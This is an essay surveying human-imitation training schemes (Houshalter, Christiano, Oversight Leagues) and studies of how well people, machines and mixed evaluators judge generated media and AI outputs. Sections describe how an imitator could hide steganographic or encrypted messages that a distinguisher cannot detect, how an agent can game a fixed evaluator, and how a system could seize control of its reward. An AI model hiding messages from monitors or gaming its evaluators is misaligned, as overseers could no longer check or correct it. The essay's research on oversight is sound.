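*The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, a post by Houshalter on the forum LessWrong, adds a human judge. It is meant as a simpler version of Stuart Armstrong's suggestion, in *The AI the best human advisor*, that an AI system could pretend to be human. One AI system answers questions, and a second estimates the probability that a human wrote the answer. The first system must find an answer that it predicts a human judge will accept with more than 50% probability. It gets no credit for raising that probability further, and instead tries to make the answer look human.

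Suppose the first system has three candidate answers with acceptance probabilities of 95%, 70% and 40%, and the second system gives them probabilities of 20%, 60% and 90% of being human. The third answer fails the threshold. Of the other two, the first system picks the one with a 70% chance of acceptance because the second system rates it more likely to be human.

The proposal is close to a mixed evaluator that rejects an answer if either the human or the machine judge does, although the human verdict is a prediction unless somebody reads the answer. Houshalter worries that the answer people are most likely to approve might be full of lies and manipulation, and expects the second system, the machine judge, to detect that no ordinary person would have written it. To avoid penalising the first system for solving a hard problem, the second estimates how likely a human is to have written the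 answer given that it is correct.

Christiano commented that the idea was good but not new, and the same as a GAN apart from the added goal of solving the problem. He thought that goal had little benefit and large drawbacks, because the system can just imitate people's successful attempts if they sometimes solve the problem, and if they almost never do, there are too few successes for the method to work anyway. In his view, the most important obstacle is that AI systems do tasks in inhuman ways, so it may be harder to train one to imitate a person than to do the task. Meeting halfway is his attempt to solve that problem.

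Another commenter suggested that the first system should run the second as one of its own calculations. If the first system instead receives the verdict as an external reward, it has an incentive to take control of that reward.

In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues tested a related method without a human judge. They used reinforcement learning to train a dialogue system to write replies that a machine discriminator couldn't distinguish from human ones. They compare the discriminator to the human evaluator in a Turing test, but since it was a neural network, their work doesn't show what a person would add.

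### What a distinguisher can detect

Every game of this kind depends on its judge detecting the differences that matter. Taylor and colleagues (2016) point out that a judge that can assess grammar but not content will train a system to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct.

*Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, also on Arbital, describes what such a judge, which it calls a distinguisher, can and can't do. If the people in the training data always solve Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, the distinguisher can tell them apart without being able to solve the puzzles itself. It only has to check that each row, column and box contains every digit once, since any mistake must come from the imitator.

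Hidden messages are a much harder case. People supply photographs of cat drawings, and the imitator produces similar photographs with a secret message encoded in them. The distinguisher can't find the message, so its verdict doesn't penalize the imitator for including it. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million brightness values. Changing only the last binary digit of each could store about 375,000 characters of text without visibly changing the picture. A human judge would miss the message too, so adding people to the discriminator wouldn't help.

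A more powerful distinguisher may not help much either, for reasons given in the discussion under Houshalter's post. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but reading it requires the private key or an enormous amount of computation. Christiano made the more general point that the imitator only has to choose one important change to a distribution, while the distinguisher has to consider every change the imitator might have made. Houshalter replied that the scenario was very unlikely, because somebody has to be waiting to decode the message, and that statistical tests could reveal encrypted digits, because the last digits in real photographs aren't perfectly random. A careful imitator might be able to copy those statistics.

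*Generating steganographic images via adversarial training* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) showed that networks can learn to hide messages in images. Those networks were trained to hide messages, so the result isn't evidence that an imitator would start doing so unprompted. Christiano noted that pure imitation neither rewards nor penalises hidden messages. Adding a second goal, such as winning a human judge's approval, could create an incentive to hide them.

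A discriminator strong enough to detect every trick may also be too strong to train the generator well. Houshalter wants the second system to have more computing power than the first, so that it can spot any trick. Christiano, citing experience with GANs, wants Eva and Arthur to remain roughly matched, because a discriminator that is far ahead may give the generator little useful feedback.

### Scoring the human answer instead

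As a remedy, *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* replaces the distinguisher with a method called retrodiction. The imitator gives a probability distribution over possible answers, and its score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person wrote. An imitator that hides no messages and gives that answer a probability of 0.02 scores −3.9. If it instead reserved half its probability for answers with hidden messages, the probability would fall to 0.01 and the score to −4.6. Hiding messages therefore lowers the score even if nobody can detect them.

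*A possible training procedure for human imitators* works out how to calculate this probability when an answer could have arisen in several ways. The imitator first generates some hidden structure, such as a parse tree, and then turns it into text. Write p for the probability of generating a structure. After seeing the human's answer, the system proposes structures that could have produced it, each with probability q. Then:

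probability of the answer ≈ average of p / q over the proposed structures

If a sentence has two possible parse trees with probabilities 0.03 and 0.01, its total probability is 0.04. Suppose a system proposes the first tree 75% of the time and the second 25%, and its score is the proposed tree's probability divided by how often it proposes that tree. It scores 0.04 with either tree, since 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04. If it always proposes the first tree, it scores 0.03. Missing an explanation lowers the average, so the system can't raise its average score by proposing badly.

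However, finding the structures may take far more computation than writing a convincing answer. Suppose a person multiplies two large prime numbers and writes down the product. An imitator can easily do the same, but to show that a particular product was likely, it has to recover the primes. Taylor and colleagues say that variational autoencoders, generative models that use a similar score, are limited in this way because these models can efficiently imitate only processes that can run in reverse. It is also hard to tell from the score whether the imitator is good. A distinguisher can immediately detect an unsolved Sudoku, but a score of −40 might be excellent or terrible, depending on how predictable people's answers are.

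A comment on *A possible training procedure for human imitators* considers another remedy, letting the judge see the generator's internal state. This can't work in a GAN, because the judge could then trivially identify the generator's samples. It could work if the judge rates how good a sample is, since knowing a sample's source doesn't determine its quality. HumanGAN's listeners judge naturalness, so in principle they could have this information, although they would probably need a machine to interpret it.

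People can also miss things that are easier to do than to detect. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, an AI system that writes novels might copy an existing book and reword it enough to defeat a text search. A person who compared the two books would see the copying, but wouldn't know which book to compare. If a looser search proposed possible sources for a person to read, the two together might catch copying that either would miss alone.

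### Oversight Leagues

Christiano's and Houshalter's games both need a good enough machine judge, but neither proposal includes a detailed method for keeping it good enough. This is the central problem in Oversight Leagues, from Paul Bricman's collection of alignment proposals, *Hypothesis Subspace*. Bricman assumes that a sufficiently capable agent can game any fixed evaluator, and that human judges can't improve quickly enough to keep up. In his proposal, the agent and a machine evaluator improve by training against each other, and the evaluator gets extra training so that it stays slightly ahead.

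Both players train against the latest version of their opponent and a mixture of earlier versions, so that neither forgets what it learned earlier. The evaluator also trains against simulated future versions of the agent, to avoid changes that the agent could easily counter. Some of the evaluator's training inputs have tiny alterations chosen to cause the largest possible error. Others come from what Bricman calls contrastive dreaming, in which a computer alters an input freely until the evaluator gives it the highest possible score, and the evaluator then learns to treat the result as a bad example.

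Some experimental evidence supports training against earlier opponents. *An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate* reports that training AI debaters worked best and was most stable when it concentrated on the past opponent that an agent handled worst. Christiano also wanted Eva to train against Arthur's earlier strategies, because the two could cycle forever if Eva responded only to the latest one. But his example method weights all the earlier strategies equally instead of concentrating on the hardest. With large language models, the cost of storing old versions limits how many can be used.

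People supply examples of good behaviour at the start and take no further part. Critics objected that many evaluators could fit these examples, and that competition with the agent needn't lead to the one people want. Suppose the examples are letters that are honest and also sound honest. When the agent learns to write lies that sound honest, the scheme treats them as bad examples because the agent wrote them. The evaluator could learn to tell them from the good examples by recognising lies, or by recognising some harmless habit of the agent's style. Bricman hoped that an endless supply of increasingly subtle bad examples would push the evaluator towards human preferences, but said he wasn't sure it would get all the way. He took the success of GANs as evidence for this and the flaws in their images as evidence against it.

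Another objection is that there may be no single scale on which an evaluator can stay ahead of the agents it judges. A crude evaluator that recognises one agent's source code could resist that agent but be fooled by almost any other, while a more sophisticated evaluator might do the reverse.

*Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test. Its agents edit their own code, and the evaluators that score them evolve too. Each evaluator stays fixed between checkpoints. At a checkpoint, challengers compete with it on an "anchor", a set of real examples with known answers, and one replaces it only if the evidence is fairly strong that the challenger is more accurate. The system then erases all the scores that depended on the old evaluator. Because replacement discards these scores, the gap between checkpoints doubles each time, so a run of 1,000 evaluations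 has only ten checkpoints.

A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of the scientific papers produced by a writer that had evolved with its evaluator, compared with 21.8% from one that had evolved against a fixed evaluator. Without the one reviewer that came from the same co-evolving system, the figures are still 42% and 26%. The advantage was small on mathematical proofs, where the best evolved system averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built system, and the hand-built system produced more proofs that were fully correct. Iacob and colleagues describe these as early results from short runs.

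Iacob and colleagues also trained a reviewer adversarially. Automated reviewers had accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones, so at each checkpoint the researchers rewarded new reviewers for catching AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. The anchor examples, whose answers were known, kept the reviewer from rejecting everything, and its accuracy on them stayed roughly the same. This addresses part of the objection to Oversight Leagues, since known answers limit how far an evaluator can drift. But the researchers acknowledge that the anchor ties the evaluator to what those answers can measure. It wouldn't reveal a failure that the anchor examples don't contain, and no person judged new outputs during the search.

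### What tests would need

| Proposal | The person's part | Evidence so far | What a test would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting halfway | Demonstrator who adapts to Eva | Argument only | A comparison of adaptive and fixed demonstrations, on a task with an independent score |
| Retrodiction | Demonstrator | Argument about hidden messages; similar scores are common in generative modelling | The same human data for a retrodictive and an adversarial imitator, with a hidden-message incentive added to both |
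| The AI that pretends to be human | Judge of the answer, and demonstrator through the human examples | Training against a machine judge alone | Systems trained on human approval, on human-likeness and on both, with a count of false answers that people accept |
| Oversight Leagues | Demonstrator at the start | A related system with a fixed anchor and no live human judge | Human labels for new outputs at every checkpoint, kept out of training, to show whether the evaluator moves towards them |

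Christiano's video game would be an easy place to begin, because its score measures how well Arthur plays without relying on Eva. Researchers could include a star that Arthur can't collect, let half the demonstrators see Eva's rule, and compare the scores of the agents trained on each group. They could also add a fault that people notice but Eva's features don't capture, such as a character that walks through walls. Meeting halfway should not remove that fault. If the demonstrators could also watch Arthur and reject his play, the same experiment would test whether a human judge removes it.

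## Telling real from generated: what people notice and what machines notice

A much simpler test than the video-game experiment can show whether people and machines make different mistakes. Researchers give both the same mix of real and generated samples, ask which are which, and check the answers against the samples' known origins. They don't train a generator on the answers, so the results only show how people and machines judge samples.

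Accuracy alone isn't enough here, because combining two judges gains little if they miss the same samples.

### Product reviews

In *Judge the Judges*, Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019) compared human and machine judges on fake product reviews from twelve text generators. They trained seven classifiers to tell the fakes from real Amazon reviews of books, electronics and films. They also recruited 900 crowdworkers, who each labelled 20 reviews, half of them generated. Five people judged each of the 3,600 reviews.

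Individual workers were right 66.6% of the time. They recognised 79% of the real reviews but only 54% of the generated ones. Taking the majority of five votes raised these figures to 88% and 57%. The gain on generated reviews was small because voting helps little when individual accuracy is close to 50%. Four of the seven classifiers were more accurate than the majority vote.

Gârbacea and colleagues also ranked the generators by how often each one fooled a judge, and no classifier's ranking correlated positively with the human one. Generators that fooled the classifiers tended not to fool people, and vice versa. The ranking from BLEU, a simple measure that counts the phrases a text shares with real reviews, was closer to the human ranking than any classifier's was. These differences are a reason to ask people, even though accuracy alone would give little reason to.

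The difference seems to come mostly from how varied the reviews are. A classifier trained on thousands of reviews can detect a lack of variety, but people who see one review at a time can't. In the experiment, the generators with the least varied output confused people the most and the classifiers the least. The workers commented on individual reviews, mentioning grammatical errors, odd wording and contradictions, and some distrusted reviews that were vague or unemotional.

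Four of the generators were GANs or close relatives, and their text fooled the classifiers best but was easy for people to spot. This is the closest the experiment comes to evidence about training, and it suggests that a generator can learn to fool classifiers without its text becoming convincing to people. However, an ordinary language model with more random word choice fooled the classifiers about as well, so the variety of the GANs' output may explain the result better than their adversarial training does.

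The researchers also treated the workers' majority verdict, instead of each review's actual origin, as the correct answer. The classifiers' rankings then moved closer to the human ones. Gârbacea and colleagues suspect that bots had written some of the Amazon reviews labeled as real, which would have misled the classifiers. But some of the change is automatic, because the new standard is based on what people find believable.

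All twelve generators date from before 2018. Modern language models rarely make the grammatical errors that revealed those generators' text as machine-written, so the accuracies no longer apply. The gap between a judge who sees one sample and a judge who has seen thousands would still exist with any generator.

### Faces

*HYPE* (2019) aimed to standardise human judgement of generated images. In its timed version, an image flashes briefly and the evaluator says whether it is real. The exposure gets shorter after a run of correct answers and longer after a mistake, until it settles near the shortest time in which that person can still tell the difference. In the untimed version, each of 30 evaluators judges 50 real and 50 generated images, and the score is the error rate, so 50% means people are guessing.

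Evaluators' error rate in telling real faces from generated ones at 64 pixels wide was 3.8% for the weakest of four GANs and 50.7% for the best, StyleGAN. At 1,024 pixels wide, their highest error rate for StyleGAN was 27.6%, and they needed about 0.36 seconds to tell its faces from real ones. Presumably the larger pictures contained more that could look wrong.

*HYPE* found no significant correlation on faces between these scores and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard automatic measure. FID statistically compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated and real images, and lower is better. For the small faces, StyleGAN had the worst FID of the four, 131.7, although people found its faces the most convincing. ProGAN, which people ranked second, had the best, 2.5. The StyleGAN faces came from a sampling method that gives up variety for quality.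 The loss of variety raises FID, but a person looking at one face at a time cannot see it. This is probably the same effect as with the reviews.

Wang, Healy and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Neural Signals to Evaluate the Quality of Generative Adversarial Network*, tried to infer people's judgements from their brain signals. Twelve people watched four images per second and looked for real faces among pictures of other things. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a voltage peak, called the P300, roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds after a rare target appears. Their measure, Neuroscore, is the average height of this peak for each GAN's faces.

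In a separate task, the same people judged faces one by one. Neuroscore correlated with their accuracy at −0.767 after the researchers subtracted each person's own average, and at −0.556 before. The correlation is negative because a GAN with easily spotted faces gets a low Neuroscore. People spotted 99.5% of the faces from the worst GAN, DCGAN, and 82% of those from the next worst, BEGAN. Neuroscore ranked the three GANs in the same order as people did, while FID and two other automatic measures ranked DCGAN above BEGAN. With only three GANs, a random ranking would match the human one a sixth of the time.

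Wang and colleagues suggest that brain signals could one day help to train GANs. But in their own results, faces from the best GAN had a higher average Neuroscore (0.84) than real faces (0.76). They think this is because real photographs have busier backgrounds, which make the face harder to pick out quickly. A generator trained on this signal might therefore learn to make plain backgrounds. Neuroscore is also only a faster way to collect human judgments, and doesn't include a machine's judgment.

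Generated faces have since become much harder for people to detect. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 2,203 students to rate 200 faces each, half of them generated by StyleGAN2. The students did no better than chance, and the machine detector beat them. The researchers had removed generated faces with visible flaws, such as warping, which people are most likely to catch. But in other experiments they review, people also did no better than chance or were only 60–65% accurate, and in some they rated generated faces as more real than photographs.

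### Captions and conversations

In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022), 549 people and 26 AI systems performed six tasks. In 25,650 trials, 1,126 human judges and ten machine judges decided whether the answers came from a person. Most of the machine judges were support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier. The table shows how often each kind of judge correctly identified answers from people and from AI systems.

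| Task | Human judges: people's answers | Human judges: AI answers | Machine judges: people's answers | Machine judges: AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 72% | 83% |
| Conversations | 66% | 47% | 65% | 67% |
| Naming objects in a picture | 53% | 63% | 90% | 72% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 79% | 80% |
| Word associations | 58% | 47% | Much better than people | Much better than people |
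| Dominant colour of a picture | 55% | 61% | Worse than people overall | Worse than people overall |

The comparison favours the machine judges, because they trained on labelled answers while the people had no training or feedback. When Zhang and colleagues tested the machine judges on an AI system whose answers they had not trained on, the judges still beat people on captions and word associations but did slightly worse than people on conversations.

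One result suggests that the two kinds of judge made different mistakes, although nobody combined their verdicts. The chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest for people to recognise and the easiest for the support vector machine. The machine judged single sentences while people read whole conversations, so a chatbot whose conversations made sense but whose sentences were distinctive would produce this pattern.

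People did far better when they could ask questions. In a live version, each judge chatted through a phone app with a person and with GPT-3.5, and every judge correctly told them apart. The judges could choose questions that an AI system would struggle with, but they may also have noticed that its replies differed in speed and length.

Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, tested how well judges do when they can read a conversation but can't ask questions. They used 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test, in which the interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time. The 109 students who read the transcripts were right 48.6% of the time. As judges, GPT-4 was right 36.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 31.4%. The students judged the most successful GPT-4 chatbot to be human in 78% of cases, but judged real people to be human in only 58%. The students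 and the interrogators came from different populations, so the lack of questions may not explain the whole gap between them.

A statistical detector did best, at 69%. It makes small changes to a message and uses a small language model to measure how much less probable the message becomes. The probability of AI-generated text tends to fall more, because its words were probable to begin with. But the researchers set the detector's cut-off using the same 500 transcripts, so its score is probably inflated.

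Rathi and colleagues report that the students and GPT-4 agreed on 56% of verdicts, close to what chance would produce. If the figures all describe the same verdicts, the share on which both were right follows from the accuracies:

both right = (agreement + human accuracy + machine accuracy − 1) / 2 = (0.56 + 0.486 + 0.364 − 1) / 2 ≈ 0.21

The students were then right and GPT-4 wrong on about 28% of transcripts, and GPT-4 was right and the students wrong on about 16%. Even a perfect rule for choosing between them would reach only about 64% accuracy, less than the statistical detector by itself. The students and GPT-4 made different mistakes, but both were wrong so often that combining them hardly helps.

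The same paper also reports that GPT-4 reached 58% after seeing earlier transcripts and its own verdicts on them, and says this matched the students' 58.2%. That seems to be a slip, since 58.2% is the share of real people whom the students took for human, and the students' overall accuracy was 48.6%. Both chatbots and detectors have changed a lot since 2024.

### Deepfake videos

The best evidence that people and machines can help each other tell real from generated media comes from video. *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2022) reports two online studies with 15,016 participants and the leading detection model of the time. People and the model were about equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. Participants who saw the model's prediction were more accurate than people or the model alone, although wrong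 predictions often made their answers worse.

*Diverse Misinformation* (2022) lists accuracies of 66% for people, 65% for the model and 73% for people assisted by the model. Whether assisted people beat the model depends heavily on the model's figure. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) later analyzed part of the data in *Beyond AI advice* and put the same model's accuracy at 78% on the 54 videos involved, which would put it ahead of assisted people at 73%. The 65% may come from a larger or harder set of videos, and a comparison is fair only if every judge sees the same ones.

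Berger and colleagues' analysis used 304 paid participants, whose average accuracy *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) also gives as 66%. These numbers allow a rough check on how much the errors overlapped. If the errors of people and model were unrelated, the two would disagree on

(0.66 × 0.22) + (0.34 × 0.78) ≈ 41% of judgements

The person and the model disagreed on 42% of cases, so their errors seem to have been almost independent. This implies that the person was right and the model wrong in about 15% of cases (the opportunity), and the reverse in about 27% (the risk). An oracle that always picked the correct judge when the two disagreed would be right about 93% of the time, 15 points better than the model alone.

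Berger and colleagues tested a practical rule that gets very little of this. A person and the model judge separately, and their verdict stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the model's verdict. On the deepfakes, this rule was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than showing people the model's prediction. The gain was 8.4 points for the least accurate third of participants and 0.9 points for the most accurate third.

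For independent judges, their formula gives the rule's accuracy as

both right + first person right, model wrong, second person right + first person wrong, model right, second person right

With the same figures, this is (0.66 × 0.78) + (0.66 × 0.22 × 0.66) + (0.34 × 0.78 × 0.66) ≈ 0.79. That is hardly better than the model's 78%, because a second person who is right 66% of the time settles many disagreements wrongly. The real figure could be lower if the same videos tend to fool both people.

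One drawback of the rule is that people correct fewer of the machine's mistakes. Berger and colleagues examined ten datasets, including ones on deepfakes, skin cancer diagnosis and fake hotel reviews. When people saw a machine verdict that contradicted their own, they adopted it only 34% of the time when it was correct, but rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. The second person in the tie-break sided with the machine 71% of the time when it was correct, but overruled it only 47% of the time when it was wrong.

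The tie-break was the most accurate overall because the machine was right on 77% of cases. But it discarded more than half of the first person's correct objections, while people who saw the machine's verdict dropped only a fifth of theirs. So a mixed evaluator designed for the highest accuracy may be a poor choice for catching rare failures. Rejecting a video if either judge objects would keep all of these correct objections, but it would also reject more real videos.

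An earlier comparison may explain some of the catches. *Deepfake detection* (2020) tested people and two neural networks on 60 deepfakes and 60 real videos. The networks, both trained on other collections of videos, struggled with deepfakes that people found very easy to spot. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also found that people beat the machine on videos, the reverse of their result for faces. But people are not dependable on videos either. In one experiment they review, viewers' accuracy was 71% on easy deepfakes and 25% on very difficult ones.

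### Voices and unfamiliar generators

The machine's dependence on its training data is clearest with speech. *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023) reports AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a random fake clip a higher "fake" score than a random real one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect judgment gives 100%. Individual listeners got about 74%, or 76% if they had heard examples of fakes first. Detectors got 100% when trained on similar clips and 25% when trained on different ones.

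A result of 25% is worse than guessing. These detectors could tell the clips apart to some extent, but they mostly got the labels backwards, often calling real speech fake. If someone had known this in advance, reversing every score would have given 75%, about as good as a single listener. People could find out whether a detector needs reversing by labelling a few clips, which takes little work and doesn't require them to be better than the detector at spotting fakes.

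Averaging many listeners' answers raised the human result to about 95%, so their mistakes were largely independent and cancelled out. A majority vote of five had improved people's judgments of reviews much less, though the two experiments used different measures and different numbers of judges. On speech, a crowd came close to the best detectors without having trained on the generator.

In more recent work, individuals still seem to struggle to tell real media from generated media. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), which studies how well crowdworkers detect manipulated audiovisual clips, cites an experiment by Cooke and colleagues in which unaided people were close to chance on images, audio and video under conditions like those online. It also notes that machine-informed crowds can outperform people or detectors alone.

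### Detection or a standard of what is acceptable

In all these tests, the task is to tell whether a sample is real or generated. In adversarial training, the computer that runs the generator already has a record of which samples it generated, so nobody has to detect them. An ordinary discriminator trains on labels from that record, and machines beat individual people on reviews, captions and speech under roughly the same conditions. Most people asked to label the samples would supply a less accurate version of a label the computer already has.

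People seem to improve detection more when the machine judge is frozen or has never seen the generator. A frozen model of human judgement can end up in this position as the generator changes. Groh and colleagues' videos are a partial exception, because their model had won a competition on the same collection of videos and people still corrected many of its mistakes. People have also done well at live questioning, but that isn't possible when the discriminator receives a finished picture or sound clip.

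For most current images and text, the stronger reason to include people is that they can judge which differences matter. A classifier might correctly identify fake speech from a faint pattern that no listener can hear. Removing that pattern would make the classifier fail, but the speech would sound no better to listeners. In HumanGAN, listeners judged which of two sounds was more natural, a judgement that cannot be made just from knowing where each sound came from.

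What people are told also affects how well they spot fakes. In *Diverse Misinformation*, people who watched videos without knowing that some might be deepfakes identified them correctly 51% of the time, compared with 66% for people in Groh and colleagues' studies, who knew what to look for. A generated face that casual viewers don't notice might satisfy a film studio, but not a bank that checks customers' identities by video. Researchers who put people into a discriminator therefore have to decide whether to tell them to look for fakes, and the generator will learn something different in each case.

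## Tests of mixed evaluators on AI outputs

Several recent experiments tested judges on whether AI outputs were correct, rather than on whether an AI system wrote them. People and AI systems judged outputs with known correct answers, and researchers then combined the two verdicts. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reported in October 2025 that a mixed evaluator checked facts more accurately than either people or the AI alone. A year later, Shi and colleagues tried a wider range of safety tasks and found that combining the verdicts added nothing on average. Neither team trained a generator on the combined verdict, so their results show only how well a mixed evaluator judges outputs that nobody has optimised to satisfy it.

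### Fact-checking with a search engine

Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini wrote in response to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the correct answer.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned from them and gave a verdict. The human raters were 475 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific, who could also search the web. Individual human raters were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of five or six of them was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote), and the AI rater was right 87.7% of the time.

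The researchers set the routing threshold at 62% confidence, which left 280 sentences for people to decide. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, so the gain from routing was

280 / 1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 1.6 percentage points

This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts.

This rule could not correct most of the AI's mistakes. At 87.7% accuracy, the AI made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 routed sentences. The other 125 were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so the human verdict didn't count. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

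Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, and they acknowledge that it might not carry over to new ones. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on one exact value. Accuracy counts catching a false sentence the same as accepting a true one that would otherwise be wrongly rejected, and the researchers don't report how the 30 or so extra correct verdicts divide between the two.

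### Showing people evidence or verdicts

The AI rater searched the web before a sentence reached a person, so Jain and colleagues tested whether people would do better if they saw some of its work. That work could easily have misled them, because people only decided the sentences on which the AI was unsure and often wrong.

The study compared one unassisted group with nine groups that each saw a different selection of the AI's output, with about 72 people in each group. Some people saw only search results, or search results with the quotations the AI had selected. Others also saw its reasoning, verdict, confidence, or some combination of these. One group saw two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", as in a very short debate.

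Only the combination of search results and quotations significantly improved on unassisted judgement. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences.

| What people saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

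The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so 0.605 × 86% accounts for 52 of the 69.8 points. The remaining 17.8 points come from the 39.5% of sentences the AI got wrong, and 17.8 / 0.395 is about 45%.

People who saw the verdict and reasoning therefore did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call the second effect over-reliance. Accepting a verdict that comes with a plausible argument takes less effort than checking it. With a quotation from a website, people have to draw their own conclusion, and the quotation can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

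People over-relied on the AI even though the interface warned them in several places that its output could be misleading. People also over-relied on it in another test, where they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. With this incentive, unassisted people did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% instead of 61.4%), but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted people. The debate caused no over-reliance but didn't help either. It contained twice as much text as the next longest version, and the researchers suspect that many people ignored it.

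Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing those sentences to this group brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. The same calculation as before gives a gain of 280 / 1,918 × (84.5% − 60.5%) = 3.5 points over the AI alone, which matches the reported result apart from rounding.

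### Practised raters

Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice. The 89.3% figure used ratings from the first round of the experiment, while the 91.3% figure used a later round that was open to all previous participants. Jain and colleagues give this as a possible reason for the later round's high accuracy.

A later round supports the suspicion. By then the rater pool was more experienced, and individual unassisted accuracy over all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing to raters gave 90.3% accuracy without assistance and 90.5% when raters saw the search results and quotations, so this assistance now made almost no difference. Showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

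The researchers think assistance stopped helping because people were already so good without it. Practised raters had probably learned to find the same evidence themselves. They would also more often have reached the correct verdict alone, so a correct AI verdict helped them less and a wrong one could do more harm. A mixed evaluator that works well with new raters may therefore need a different design a few months later.

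### People who review an AI's criticisms

An earlier OpenAI experiment suggests another role for the person. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models to criticise code written by AI systems. On code with naturally occurring errors, the models' criticisms beat human ones in 63% of comparisons, and the models found more bugs than paid human reviewers. The models also sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist.

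Teams of a human reviewer and an AI critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. The people mainly removed false alarms, which is useful for training a generator because it would otherwise learn to avoid harmless features of its output. This isn't evidence that people caught failures the machine had missed.

### When uncertain questions are hard for everyone

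*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested routing on more varied questions, including graduate-level science, long stories, logic puzzles and detecting deception. More than 420 people took part. The AI judge, GPT-5-mini, answered each question 20 times. On 952 test questions, the human raters' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time, and GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time.

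People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing between them would have reached 77.8% accuracy. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The researchers estimate that their experiment had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of this size, so the result is compatible with no gain.

The same sum that explains Jain and colleagues' success also explains why routing failed here. On the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini's confidence was lowest, it was right 37.7% of the time, and unassisted people were right 28.4% of the time. Sending all of these questions to people would have changed overall accuracy by

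122 / 952 × (28.4% − 37.7%) = −1.2 percentage points

The AI was unsure about these questions because they were hard, and most of them were hard for people too.

The researchers then showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy on the 122 questions rose to 38.3%, just above the AI's. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and only the first was statistically significant. The researchers interpret this as over-reliance, though it is milder than what Jain and colleagues found, because people did no worse than before on the questions the AI got wrong. But people adopting correct AI answers does not improve a router's results, because the router could have used those answers anyway.

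A second kind of assistance split each question into smaller ones and gave people the parts on which the AI was unsure. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required a search. It had no effect on accuracy in detecting deception. For example, GPT-5-mini produced smaller questions about gardening when given a conversation about gardening, and nobody had to answer whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

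### Different mistakes on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues wanted tasks on which both people and current AI models make mistakes. They reviewed more than 40 existing test sets and rejected those on which a model scored 70% or more in a trial. Eight datasets with 3,957 items remained. The tasks included deciding whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI system's message was deceptive, whether an AI agent was sabotaging its work, and which of two replies a user had preferred. A total of 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements. Each item received three judgements without assistance and three with each of two kinds of assistance.

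On these items, unassisted people scored 62.5% and Sonnet scored 65.3%. An oracle scored 78.0%, because people could correct Sonnet on 12.7% of the items. This share would probably be smaller on ordinary AI outputs, since the researchers chose tasks that models find hard.

The errors that people corrected varied by task. On one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Used alone as a discriminator, Sonnet would have let those 48 through. People were also more cautious with safe tasks, refusing 15 that Sonnet correctly accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people correctly accepted.

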